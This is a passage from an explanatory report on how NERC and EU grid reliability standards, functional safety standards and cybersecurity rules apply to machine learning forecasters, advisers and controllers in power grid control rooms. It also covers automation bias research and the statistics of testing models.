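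A good score is also weak evidence of how a model will perform in rare conditions. A model such as ERCOT's might score well all autumn and then fail in the first ice storm. The failure would show up in the area control error within minutes, but by then operators would already be short of power.

BAL-001 requires companies to keep the data behind their scores for the current year and the previous three, at the rate at which they calculated the error. After such an event, investigators could therefore follow the imbalance at intervals of a few seconds. But the standard does not require companies to keep the forecast, the version of the model or its training data, so a company could comply fully and still be unable to reproduce the forecast that caused the shortage.

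### The assessment every 30 minutes

A grid can be balanced at exactly 60 Hz while one line is about to overload. TOP-001 therefore requires each transmission operator to ensure that a real-time assessment takes place at least once every 30 minutes. *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), by ReliabilityFirst, one of six regional bodies that monitor compliance for NERC, quotes NERC's definition of the assessment as an evaluation that uses real-time data to assess present conditions and those that would follow a possible failure. ReliabilityFirst describes it as a "(human) assessment" of the results from the state estimator, the contingency analysis and other sources. On that reading, running a program every five minutes does not meet the requirement by itself, because a person has to consider the results.

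That reading comes from advice on internal controls. The standard itself accepts as evidence dated checklists or dated computer logs showing when the assessment took place. These records prove that an assessment happened on time, but they give little indication of whether anyone thought about it or whether the analysis was good.

A transmission operator that normally simulates 2,000 possible failures might save time by training a neural network to pick the 200 most dangerous and simulating only those. The definition of a real-time assessment names no particular algorithm, so it does not forbid the network as such. Suppose the network leaves out a transformer whose loss would overload a nearby line. The operator's log would still show an assessment every half hour. TOP-001 also requires the operator to start its operating plan when monitoring or an assessment identifies a breach of a limit,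 but this assessment would identify none, so the requirement, read literally, would not be triggered.

Other parts of the standard narrow this gap. Transmission operators must use their reliability coordinator's method for deciding whether the grid is beyond a limit, and the suggested evidence includes the set of failures they test. If the method requires testing all 2,000 failures, a company cannot skip 1,800 of them based on a neural network's output. When two calculations of a limit differ, the company must use the stricter one. If a learned model rates a line at 1,100 MW and a neighbour has calculated 1,000 MW, the company must stay within 1,000 MW.

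TOP-001 is strictest about interconnection reliability operating limits, NERC's term for limits whose breach could make the grid unstable or start a cascading blackout. Each limit can be exceeded only for a set maximum time, which NERC's glossary caps at 30 minutes. A company that exceeds the limit for longer violates the standard, even if its software did not detect the breach. For ordinary limits, a company's duty to respond depends on what its tools and staff detect, so the quality of the tools matters a great deal.

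The 30-minute assessment is still due when a tool fails. Staff from FERC, NERC and the regional bodies visited or spoke with nine reliability coordinators and transmission operators and concluded that the companies could cope with limited losses of data or tools because they had backups, according to T&D World's *FERC, NERC, Regional Entity Staff Make Recommendations for Grid Operating Assessments*. NERC's *Real-time Assessments* (2021), a presentation of the review's findings, advises companies to prepare an alternative assessment and decide in advance when to switch to it. It gives 10 and 15 minutes as examples, which would leave at least 15 minutes to complete the assessment. It also recommends assigning roles and holding drills.

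NERC has for years accepted simple backup methods for real-time assessments. NERC's *TOP-001-3 R13 and IRO-008-2 R4 Real Time Assessments*, guidance for an earlier version of the standard, covers ways to comply without advanced software, even after a control room loses its whole energy management system. A company could therefore use a machine learning tool in its assessment and still comply if the tool failed, provided that staff still know the older method.

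This works best when a tool fails visibly. A frozen screen starts the 10-minute clock, but a neural network that keeps producing plausible but wrong answers does not. Staff will also get less practice for the day the software fails if it takes over the routine version of a task. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) point out in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* that some high-impact tasks are so rare that a person may never perform them in a career, yet must stay able to do so.

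TOP-001 requires companies to give control-room staff the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of their monitoring and assessment tools. If a vendor wants to take a contingency-screening model offline at 5 p.m. on a hot day, the staff on shift must be able to refuse. An overnight update that replaces the model without interrupting service is harder to classify. It might count as maintenance, but the company could also treat it as a routine data update and install it without asking staff for approval.

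### Quality of data, analysis and alarms

TOP-010-1(i), the standard on real-time monitoring and analysis, comes closest to regulating the tools themselves. It requires each transmission operator to have a procedure for the quality of the analysis in its real-time assessments. The procedure must include criteria for judging quality, a way to show the quality to control-room operators, and steps for dealing with problems. Transmission operators and balancing authorities have a similar duty for the data they use. NERC lets each company set its own criteria.

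The criteria are fairly obvious for a conventional state estimator, because the software can report when the calculation fails to reach a solution or when the solution is far from the meter readings. A neural network that screens contingencies always gives an answer, even when the grid looks nothing like its training data, so the company has to add an outside check. For example, it could randomly choose 20 of the 1,800 cases that the network screened out in each half-hour cycle and simulate them with conventional software.

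If the network has wrongly dismissed one dangerous case, a random check has a 20 in 1,800 chance, or about 1.1%, of finding it in a given cycle. Over the 48 cycles in a day, the chance rises to about 41%, assuming the mistake persists. Random checks would probably uncover a lasting weakness within a few days, but would usually miss a danger that lasted an hour. A company could improve the odds by running every case in full when the weather or the power flows are unusual. TOP-010 doesn't require random checks or full runs, but the duty to set quality criteria gives an auditor a reason to ask what the company does instead.

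TOP-010 also directly addresses the Ohio alarm failure of 2003 by requiring transmission operators and balancing authorities to have a separate monitor that notifies staff when the alarm processor has failed. The monitor can detect that a program has stopped, but it would probably not detect that a language model had left the most important alarm out of its summary, because the program would still be running normally.

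A tool like EPRI's aLLarMa is therefore safest as an addition to the ordinary alarm list, which staff can still read. The list is a limited safeguard, though, because staff would have the least time to check the tool's summary against it during a flood of alarms, when the summary would be most useful.

Demand forecasts probably fall outside most of the requirements for real-time assessments, because those assessments cover the grid's present condition and what would happen if something failed now, whereas a forecast covers the coming hours. A neural network that screens contingencies therefore needs documented quality criteria, while one that forecasts tomorrow's demand can be judged mainly by its effect on the balancing scores, even though a bad forecast may cause trouble on the grid.

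### The European operating rules

The EU's counterpart is the system operation guideline, Commission Regulation 2017/1485. It defines five grid states: normal, alert, emergency, blackout and restoration. Each operator must determine its grid's state in real time and run a contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes, twice as often as NERC requires an assessment.

The guideline is also more explicit about tools, requiring operators to ensure that their facilities for state estimation, frequency control and security analysis are available, reliable and backed up. If a failure makes these unavailable for more than 30 minutes, the grid counts as being in an emergency state, even if every line is within its limits. As in North America, a machine learning model that has crashed clearly counts as unavailable, but one that runs on time and gives wrong answers may not.

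For balancing, the guideline relies more on yearly statistics. In continental Europe and the Nordic countries, operators average their control error over quarter-hours. The average must fall outside a first range in fewer than 30% of the year's quarter-hours, and outside a wider second range in fewer than 5%. An operator can therefore exceed the wider range about 1,750 times a year, or for almost 440 hours, before missing the target. One bad evening can violate NERC's 30-minute limit but hardly affects an operator's result under the European targets. Under those targets, a regular fault in a forecasting model would become visible only as the year's figures accumulated.

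### NERC's advice on AI

NERC has addressed machine learning in control rooms through nonbinding advice. The main recommendation of its 2024 white paper on real-time operations is that the control-room operator should have the final say. This goes beyond the TOP-001 standard, which requires a company to act but does not require a person to approve each action. Requiring that approval would make automatic generation control impossible.

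One reason for the recommendation is that a person on shift may know facts the model lacks, such as that a crew is working near a line or that a meter has been unreliable all week. Another is that a human decision fits the existing system of responsibility. The company is already accountable under TOP-001, and NERC requires operators to hold a credential, but no equivalent exists for a model.

NERC was more ambitious in *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which it sent to the US Department of Energy in April 2024. The document lists possible uses of AI, including controlling voltage, stability and frequency, and restoring power after a blackout. It also suggests that AI could make protection settings adaptive, so that people would no longer have to change them. NERC called this a preliminary view, and a footnote gives the sources as publicly available information,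 including a 2016 slide presentation and some AI-generated material. The list is therefore a collection of ideas and does not amount to NERC's approval of learned controllers.

In that document, NERC expects AI tools to let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones, which would help an industry short of skilled staff. This benefit is hard to reconcile with the white paper's advice, because a person can overrule a model only if they can tell that it is wrong. If a company uses the model to replace experience, the person with the final say may lack the experience to recognize the model's errors.

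NERC has also considered using AI in its own work. More than 1,800 organisations keep evidence that they comply with over 100 standards, and NERC suggested that AI might assess routine compliance while its staff review the cases the software flags. As in California's outage reviews, a case the software failed to flag could get little attention.

Since then, NERC and FERC's work on mandatory rules related to AI has concerned data centres as electricity customers. Work on AI as a control-room tool has been educational. In March, Texas RE (2026), NERC's regional body for Texas, held a talk on how AI models work, how grid operators use them and how to reduce the risks. No reliability standard appears to set specific requirements for machine learning in the control room, so whether the operator has the final say still depends mainly on company policy.

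### Experiments on people using automated advice

Psychologists have studied for decades whether people catch a machine's mistakes. Most of the experiments come from aviation and medicine, but they are useful here because the tasks are similar to a grid operator's. A trained or briefed person watches several sources of information, receives advice from a usually reliable program, and has to notice when the advice is wrong.

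*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested students on a simulated flight task. One group monitored the instruments without help. The other had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses, but the students made the final decisions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to announce an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the group without one. When it recommended the wrong response, its users followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments, which they knew to be fully reliable, contradicted it.

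The first result is the more worrying one for control rooms, because it means that adding a good warning tool can make people worse at noticing what the tool misses. To detect this, a utility would have to test staff and software together, including on cases where the tool fails. Comparing the tool's misses with those of the utility's old software would not reveal it.

People may monitor an automatic system less closely after it has worked well for a long time. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer and manage fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the gauges. Participants whose system had constant reliability detected about 33% of its failures, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability detected about 82%. When watching the gauges was their only task, participants caught nearly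 all the failures. Control-room operators seldom have only one task. Cassiadoro and colleagues describe staff who handle several linked tasks at once during an event, each with its own deadline, and must decide which to do first.

Professional training helps less than one might hope. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating:

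| Experience | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well, which supports NERC's hope that AI can help junior staff perform like senior ones. But the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced when the suggestions were wrong. A utility that judged a tool on ordinary days, when its suggestions are usually right, could easily conclude that it no longer needed its senior operators.

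How a tool presents its output also matters. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a display showing where the ice was, and nine had a display showing what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, and those shown what to do did worst. For a grid, this favours a tool that shows an operator which line is in danger over one that only names a switch to open, unless the tool is almost never wrong.

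Better design can reduce overreliance on AI advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people AI advice on replacing ingredients in meals. Some designs made participants think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. These designs reduced overreliance more than adding an explanation to the advice did, though participants liked them least. A control room could use the same approach for next-day outage reviews, but it would be harder to justify during a fast-moving emergency.

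None of the participants in these experiments ran a power grid, so the percentages do not carry over directly. Control-room operators work in teams, train on simulators and can often check a result with a second program, all of which may help them catch errors. On the other hand, 30% of the later suggestions in the mammography test were wrong. A production tool should fail far less often, which would give its users less reason to stay alert. The experiments are strong evidence that people who have the right to overrule a machine will not always do so when they should, but they do not provide a good estimate of how often grid operators would make this mistake.

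### Time to decide

The value of giving a person the final say also depends on how much time they have to decide. California's staff review outage requests a day ahead, but about 40 hours of work spread over roughly 700 daily requests leaves less than three and a half minutes for each. In that time, a reviewer can read a summary and check one doubtful point but cannot repeat the analysis, so they have to rely on the tool to show where the doubtful points are.

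In the balancing example, the area has 30 minutes to return within its limit after exceeding it. If staff need 10 minutes to recognise that the forecast is wrong and a gas turbine needs another 10 to start, they have 10 minutes to decide. A recommendation could help a great deal, and staff would have just enough time to question it. In a five-minute dispatch cycle, nobody can examine every forecast and instruction, so people can realistically only watch for odd results and intervene when they see one.

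ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) describes large customers suddenly dropping off the grid, and power flows swinging back and forth, within seconds, events that NERC found left "little or no room" for a real-time response. Requiring a person to approve each action would in effect rule out any software fast enough to help. For such events, people have to exercise their final say beforehand, when they decide what the software may do, and afterwards, when they decide whether to leave it switched on.

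Cassiadoro and colleagues write that staff will not accept a control-room tool unless they can take manual control of it. Manual control is a weaker safeguard than approval of each action, because the first mistake takes effect before anyone can stop it. It is still useful when the software makes a series of small adjustments, as a voltage controller might, and an operator can see the trend, but it is much less useful for a scheme that disconnects a city's supply in a single step.

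## Certification and approval before equipment enters service

The operating standards apply once a tool is in use, but other rules apply earlier. NERC certifies the organisations that run the North American grid and the people in their control rooms, reliability coordinators review certain automatic schemes before the owners switch them on, and laboratories test relays and inverters before utilities install them. These checks focus on people and on equipment that acts automatically, so a forecasting or advisory model can usually enter service without anyone outside the company examining it.

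### Organisations and control-room operators

Before a company can act as a reliability coordinator, balancing authority or transmission operator, NERC has to certify it. Reviewers look at its procedures, staff, facilities and tools, and visit the control room. They might well ask about any machine learning forecaster the company relies on and what staff do when it fails. They would not measure the forecaster's errors, because the certification procedure sets no accuracy requirement for forecasts. NERC can review a certified company again after a major change, such as moving its control centre or altering its energy management system in a way that materially affects what operators can see or do. Adding one model to that system probably wouldn't prompt a new review, though replacing the whole system could.

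A separate standard, PER-003-2, requires these companies to staff their real-time desks with operators who hold a NERC certificate, which they earn by passing an exam and keep through continuing education. A company therefore cannot leave a desk to software alone. But the exam covers grid operation in general, and passing it is not evidence that an operator can spot a mistake in the particular model they use.

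NERC's training standard, PER-005-2, comes closer to addressing that question. Each company must list the real-time reliability tasks its operators perform, train them, and verify that they can do the work. When a task changes, the company has six months to verify again. A model that recommends which lines to disconnect in an emergency would arguably change the task. The company could then test its staff on cases where the model is wrong, as the mammography researchers did with radiologists, but the standard does not require it to.

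### Remedial action schemes

A learned controller would face its most thorough review if it were part of a remedial action scheme. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the standard PRC-012-2, which FERC approved in September 2017, requires the owner of a new or "functionally modified" scheme to send its design to the reliability coordinator. The coordinator has four months to review it unless the two agree on another schedule. The owner must resolve every reliability problem the coordinator finds before switching the scheme on.

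Suppose two lines connect a group of power stations to a city. The present scheme arms itself when the combined flow exceeds 500 MW. Once armed, it trips a 300 MW generator if one line fails, to protect the other. The owner wants to replace the 500 MW rule with a neural network that reads 200 measurements and arms the scheme only when losing one line would endanger the other. This changes the scheme's logic and the conditions it monitors, so it is a functional modification and needs approval.

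The owner has to supply the detection logic and the settings that control it, along with technical studies and a description of how it will test the scheme. The reviewer then uses a checklist to judge, among other things, whether the logic appropriately links the scheme's actions to events on the grid. A reviewer could judge this for the old rule by reading one line, but reading all 50,000 of the network's parameters wouldn't settle it, so the reviewer would have to rely on tests. NERC doesn't set a number of tests, but it lets the coordinator request more information on any aspect of a scheme. One coordinator could therefore ask for 10,000 simulated cases while another approved the same network after 50.

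The review is stronger on what happens if the scheme acts when it shouldn't. Unless the coordinator has classed a scheme as having limited impact, the owner must show that an unwanted operation caused by any single faulty component would leave the grid stable, with no cascading failures and with equipment and voltages within their limits. An engineer can assume that the scheme trips the 300 MW generator at a bad moment and simulate the result. The reason for the mistake hardly matters, so the test works as well for a neural network as for a relay. The requirement arguably doesn't cover a network that misjudges a situation, since it may have no faulty component, but the reviewer's checklist separately includes confirming that someone has identified the effects of incorrect operation.

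Failure to act is harder to deal with. The owner must show that no single component failure would stop the scheme from working, usually by installing two of each component. This works for relays because two seldom break on the same day, but two copies of one neural network will make the same mistake when given the same measurements. A backup would have to use a different method, such as the old 500 MW rule running in parallel.

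Once the scheme is running, a planning coordinator must re-evaluate it at least every five years. The owner must take part in a functional test every six years, or every twelve if the scheme has limited impact. Within 120 days of any operation or failure to operate, the owner must also help analyse what happened. Five years is a sensible interval for a fixed rule on a slowly changing grid, but a model retrained every morning, as ERCOT's forecasters are, would go through more than 1,800 versions in that time. Under NERC's classification, lowering a trigger from 500 to 450 MW is only an adjustment, while rewriting the logic is a modification. NERC gives no example that resembles retraining.

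Many automatic controls are not subject to this review. NERC's glossary excludes automatic generation control, automatic reclosing of lines, most voltage-regulating controllers, and automatic sequences that a control-room operator starts manually. A learned voltage controller, one of the more likely early uses of closed-loop machine learning, could therefore enter service without this review, as could an assistant that carries out a ten-step switching plan after an operator approves it with one click.

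### Type tests for relays and inverters

In a type test, a laboratory tests a sample of a product, and the result applies to every unit of the same design. Inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels and batteries into the grid's alternating current, are one example. Under the US test standard IEEE 1547.1, a laboratory connects the inverter to a power source that imitates the grid, varies the voltage and frequency, and records the response. For example, if voltage rises above 120% of normal, the inverter must by default disconnect within 0.16 seconds. Relay makers run comparable tests of accuracy, speed and resistance to interference under the IEC 60255 series, and utilities test each relay again after installation, using its own settings.

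These tests would check a neural network inside the device only by its responses. That is reasonable when the device follows fixed thresholds. If a relay does not trip at 990 amps but does at 1,010, an engineer who knows the design can safely infer that it will trip at 1,100. The inference is weaker for a network that uses the whole current waveform, because an unusual waveform at 1,100 amps may be unlike anything in its training data.

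At least one relay product already contains such a network, described in PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report by a working group of the power industry's main relay committee. When lightning strikes one of a line's three conductors, relays can disconnect that conductor alone and reconnect it about a second later. Sometimes the two live conductors keep a weak "secondary" arc burning on the third, and reconnecting that conductor before the arc goes out brings the fault back and trips the whole line. The network uses the voltage on the disconnected conductor to detect whether the arc has gone out. In one recorded case, the relay could have used this information to reconnect after 0.5 seconds instead of 1.2.

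The developers trained the network mostly on simulated arcs and added many recordings from customers. The relay combines the network's output with the results of conventional methods based on harmonics and voltage angles, which limits the harm if the network is wrong. PSRC shows three recordings in which the network performed well, but gives no error rate. Because automatic reclosing is outside the definition of a remedial action scheme, PRC-012 would not require a reliability coordinator to review the network.

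A type test also does not establish whether a relay's settings suit the line it protects. After a blackout in part of Colombia, where a relay had failed to trip a 115 kV line, engineers used a search program to propose new settings. The program combined evolutionary optimisation with fuzzy logic, which is AI in a broad sense but not machine learning. On the program's own scale, its settings scored 50.2%, against 27.8% for conventional ones. The engineers found that the relay could still react to some faults beyond the end of the line, and the settings they chose included a 100-millisecond delay in its fastest zone. The relay's certificate would have been valid whether the settings were good or bad, and the same would be true of settings from EPRI's planned protection agent.

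### Functional safety and integrity levels

Some industries approve automatic safety equipment through a more demanding process, based on IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers electronic systems that keep machinery from harming people or the environment, such as one that shuts down an overspeeding turbine. IEC (2010) marks the standard's software part as highly relevant to smart grids. NERC's standards do not require IEC 61508 for control-room software, so power companies usually adopt it because of a contract, an insurer or workplace safety law. The IEC leaves product certification to independent bodies.

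The standard works with safety integrity levels, or SILs, which express how dependable a safety function has to be. Engineers begin with the hazard. If a turbine would overspeed dangerously once a year without protection, and the company can tolerate one such accident in 2,000 years, the shutdown system may fail no more than once in 2,000 demands. That puts it in SIL 3. The table gives the limits for functions that have to act no more than about once a year, with the number of failure-free trials that would demonstrate each limit statistically:

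| Level | Permitted chance of failure on demand | Failure-free trials needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | below 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | below 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | below 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

In practice, IEC 61508 assigns each SIL a set of development techniques to keep mistakes out of software, with stricter ones at higher levels, instead of requiring developers to prove the software by running that many trials. This is because a valve wears out at random, at a rate engineers can estimate, while a programming mistake is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever the wrong inputs arrive.

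AI fits badly into that scheme. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), the 2010 edition does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, because it can make software harder to understand, predict and test. Yet *AI at work* (2021) notes that the same edition elsewhere calls AI a very efficient way to predict and correct faults. Both passages concern software that uses AI to correct faults, and their writers were not thinking of a neural network that decides when to trip a generator. A developer can also still try to justify a "not recommended" technique to an assessor, so the rating is not a ban.

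*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) suggests that an assistance system normally needs no safety integrity level (SIL) if a person can always override it. That would exempt most of today's grid tools, including California's outage assistant. But it relies heavily on the override, which experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt. A hazard analysis should estimate how often the person would catch a mistake in the time available, and assign a SIL if that is not often enough.

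### The new edition and the work on AI

The 2010 text is about to change. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) gives 13 November 2026 as the closing date for voting on Part 1 of the third edition and lists a clarification on AI among the main changes. The 2010 edition was still the published one when voting closed. The new approach builds on TR 5469, a technical report that IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in January 2024. That report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), observes that mature safety standards either do not deal with AI or forbid it.

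TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can use existing standards to show that class I technology is safe. For class II, they need additional methods, which are available. For class III, no adequate methods are known yet. A decision tree with ten branches could be class I, because an engineer can check every branch, while a large language model that controlled circuit breakers would probably be class III. The report also covers AI that helps design a safety function, and an agent that proposes relay settings does roughly that.

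In 2025 the British standards body, BSI, consulted on a draft of the new Part 1, which had the same title as the 2010 standard. The draft applied to class I software, and to class II software only when used together with ISO/IEC TS 22440. TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, isn't finished. One of its parts, a set of worked examples, was still a committee draft when a voting and comment period closed in April 2026. TR 5469 is informative, so a company can follow its advice but cannot be certified against it. If the final Part 1 keeps the draft's approach, the maker of a class II relay will also need TS 22440.

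Some researchers doubt that safety integrity levels (SILs) are the right tool. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that simple rules matching techniques to a SIL can hardly work for machine learning, and proposes assurance cases instead. In an assurance case, the developer sets out a structured argument, with evidence, that the chosen measures are sufficient for a particular use. This suits a neural network better, but an assessor has to judge each argument on its merits, and two assessors may disagree. Ladkin's *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) still described how to verify machine learning in safety-critical systems as an open question.

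### Why field tests are not enough

If nobody can verify a model by reading it, the obvious alternative is to test it until the results are convincing. The arithmetic is discouraging. If a model fails on a fraction $p$ of demands, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

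$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 trials if one fails.

Such trials accumulate slowly on real grids. PSRC cites the State Grid Corporation of China, which had around 2,000 faults in a year on 620,000 km of high-voltage lines, or one for every 310 km. At that rate, a relay on a single 310 km line would take 3,000 years to see 3,000 faults. The whole network would have that many in 18 months, but they would count only if a fault on one line were a fair test for a relay on another, which the working group doubts. These figures are for ordinary faults, and a remedial action scheme that has to act twice a year would take 1,500 years to reach 3,000 demands.

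Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. The working group calculates that protection with a 99.9% success rate, installed across the thousands of networks in a major grid, would produce dozens of wrong or missed operations every day. Conventional relays do much better. They have not each handled 3,000 real faults correctly either, but engineers do not rely on trials alone to trust them, because they can read the relays' logic and know from decades of service how the design behaves.

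The trials also have to be independent. Testing one recorded lightning fault 3,000 times with slightly different currents is closer to one trial than to 3,000. PSRC recommends testing at least two critical scenarios with real data before accepting an AI tool. Two scenarios can expose a gross mistake, but by the same formula they provide almost no evidence of a low failure rate.

### What simulation adds

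For a device that acts only in rare emergencies, most of the evidence has to come from simulation. A simulator can run 30,000 disturbances in the time a grid takes to produce one, including combinations that have never happened. Engineers can also use it to look for weaknesses by starting from a case the model nearly got wrong and making the conditions gradually more severe.

But the bound then applies to the simulated grid. Suppose a fraction $q$ of real disturbances are unlike anything in the simulator. The real failure rate is

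$$p = (1-q)\,p_{sim} + q\,p_{new}$$

where $p_{sim}$ is the failure rate on the kinds of disturbance the simulator covers, and $p_{new}$ is the rate on the rest. After 30,000 clean simulations, $p_{sim}$ is below 1 in 10,000. If only 1% of real disturbances are new, and the model fails on half of those, the real rate is about 1 in 200. Another million simulations would hardly change that figure, because nearly all the risk is in the 1%. The formula even flatters the simulator a little, since it assumes that the simulated cases occur in realistic proportions and respond as the real equipment would.

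There is reason to think that $q$ is not zero. PSRC notes that real faults often look different from simulated ones, and that models trained on data do poorly on patterns they have not seen. Conventional relays also fail on unusual faults, but in ways that engineers can predict and correct. The working group therefore wants evaluations to include field data, whatever the model was trained on, and suggests first running a new scheme in a monitoring mode, where engineers can see what it would have done. A year of monitoring would include thousands of harmless switching events, which would provide good evidence about false trips, but so few serious faults that it would provide much less evidence about missed ones.

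### Limits around a model

Another approach is to certify a simple safeguard rather than the model. TR 5469 covers conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment within safe limits. For example, a short fixed program could block any command from a learned voltage controller that would take voltage more than 5% from normal. An assessor could test that program exhaustively. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a working group of control-system suppliers, describes an earlier version of this idea, in which engineers placed complex digital controllers inside a simple logic device that they could test in full.

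A limiter works well against excessive action but is little use when the danger is that the model does nothing, as when a remedial action scheme fails to trip a generator. The conventional system would then have to detect the emergency and act on its own, which may make the model seem redundant. The model could still be justified on economic grounds if it handled ordinary cases more precisely, with the old rule set to act later as a backstop.

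The suppliers want regulators to draw a "bright line" based on the type of AI. Under their proposal, machine learning that engineers can test deterministically could control even the most critical systems by itself, while generative AI could only advise a person. They argue that the lack of guidance makes companies reluctant to invest. The line is simple, but it depends on a loose use of "deterministic". A fixed neural network gives repeatable test results, but it can still give the same wrong answer every time in a situation that nobody tested. The briefing also describes machine learning that adjusts itself as it runs, and ISO/IEC warns that such continuous changes undermine earlier testing.

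### Certificates for AI management

A vendor may offer a utility a different kind of assurance, a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. This standard, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. The vendor needs an AI policy, clearly assigned responsibilities, a process for assessing risks and effects on others, controls over its suppliers, and regular monitoring and internal audits. An outside auditor examines records and interviews staff to check whether the vendor follows its own procedures.

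Certification has some value for a power company because an auditor ought to notice when nobody is responsible for maintaining a model, which is the gap that ended PJM's interchange forecasting project. A certificate may cover only one department or product line, so a buyer should check that its stated scope includes the team that builds the forecaster.

An auditor certifying a company to ISO/IEC 42001 does not test how well its model forecasts, and the standard sets no maximum error. A company could hold the certificate while its model missed late-afternoon demand by 16%, provided it had assessed the risk, monitored the errors and followed its own procedure for dealing with them. The certificate does not replace the conformity assessment that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk AI systems, or a type test of the relay that runs the model.

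## Cybersecurity rules and control of software changes

Cybersecurity rules apply for as long as a system runs, whereas certification mostly happens before it enters service. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards include the closest thing NERC has to a general rule on software changes. The standards are meant to keep attackers out, so they treat a machine learning tool as a computer that someone might break into and do little to ensure that its output is right. A commentator on the industry site Energy Central points out that almost all of the standards predate generative AI and contain nothing for or against it.

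### Which software the standards cover

The CIP standards first classify the device that runs a program. A device is a "BES Cyber Asset" (BES stands for bulk electric system) if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs to run reliably. The 15 minutes start when the device does the wrong thing or fails to act when needed, even if an attacker broke in six months earlier. A company must also ignore redundancy, so it cannot exclude a controller on the ground that a second line would carry the power if the first one tripped.

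Sorting devices this way is laborious. In *CIP-002-5 Wars of Religion, Part I*, Alrich (2013) quotes an early draft with two steps and counts 14 steps in the final version.

The company then rates each system as high, medium or low impact, under a scheme that FERC approved in 2013. ReliabilityFirst's *The Lighthouse* explains that high ratings are for major control centres, and medium ratings are for other larger control centres and for large substations and generators. Everything else is rated low. A balancing authority's control centre is rated high if it is responsible for at least 3,000 MW of generation in one interconnection. The rating depends on the site, so a simple program in a major control centre is subject to stricter rules than a neural network at a small wind farm.

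Suppose an attacker corrupts a day-ahead forecaster at noon, and it immediately predicts 200 MW too little demand for 6 p.m. the next day. The grid is not short of power until 30 hours after the false forecast, so the forecaster fails the 15-minute test and is not a BES Cyber Asset, even though the error could put the company outside its balancing limit.

A real-time adviser is harder to classify. If it gives a false recommendation to open a switch and the operator does so two minutes later, a line could overload well within the 15 minutes. The definition has no exception for human approval, and the experiments on automation bias weaken any argument by the company that the operator caused the harm. California's outage assistant would probably fall outside the definition because it mostly handles next-day requests. A closed-loop controller that adjusts voltage every few seconds clearly meets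 the test.

Software that the 15-minute test leaves out can still fall under the rules because of where it runs. A control centre's main systems sit inside an "electronic security perimeter", a protected network with controlled entry points. Any other computer on that network is a "protected cyber asset", and many of the same rules apply to it because an attacker who took it over could use it to reach the rest of the network.

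| Tool and place | Harm within 15 minutes? | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead forecaster on the office network | No | Outside the CIP standards |
| The same forecaster on a major control centre's protected network | No | Protected cyber asset |
| Five-minute forecaster feeding dispatch in that centre | Probably | High impact |
| Real-time switching adviser in that centre | Probably | High impact |
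| Learned voltage controller at a large substation | Yes | Medium impact |
| Learned controller at a 100 MW wind farm | Yes | Low impact |

The last row matters because the change-control standard, CIP-010, applies only to high and medium-impact systems and their associated equipment, so the wind farm's owner does not have to record which version of the controller is running. The owner does have duties under CIP-003-9, which took effect on 1 April 2026 according to ReliabilityFirst. Among other things, it must be able to tell when a vendor is connected remotely and to cut the connection. In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved a successor, CIP-003-11, with stronger protection for low-impact systems.

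### What CIP-010 counts as a change

The version now in force, CIP-010-4, relies on a "baseline configuration", a record of what is on each system. NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024), a draft of the next version that marks every alteration to the current one, shows the five items a baseline must include:

- the operating system or firmware, with its version
- commercial or open-source application software, with its version
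- custom software
- network ports that other machines can reach
- security patches

A change counts if it departs from that record. Suppose a major control centre runs version 4.2 of a switching adviser and the vendor sends version 4.3. The version number is in the baseline, so someone has to authorise and document the update. Staff first work out which security controls it could affect, such as logins, open ports, malware protection and event logs. If the vendor provides a way to check, they also verify that the file came from the vendor and that nobody has altered it.

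Because the centre is high impact, staff must then test the update before using it in production, normally on a test system, and record how that system differs from the production system. Medium-impact sites can skip this test. After installation, both kinds of site check that the security controls still work and update the baseline within 30 days.

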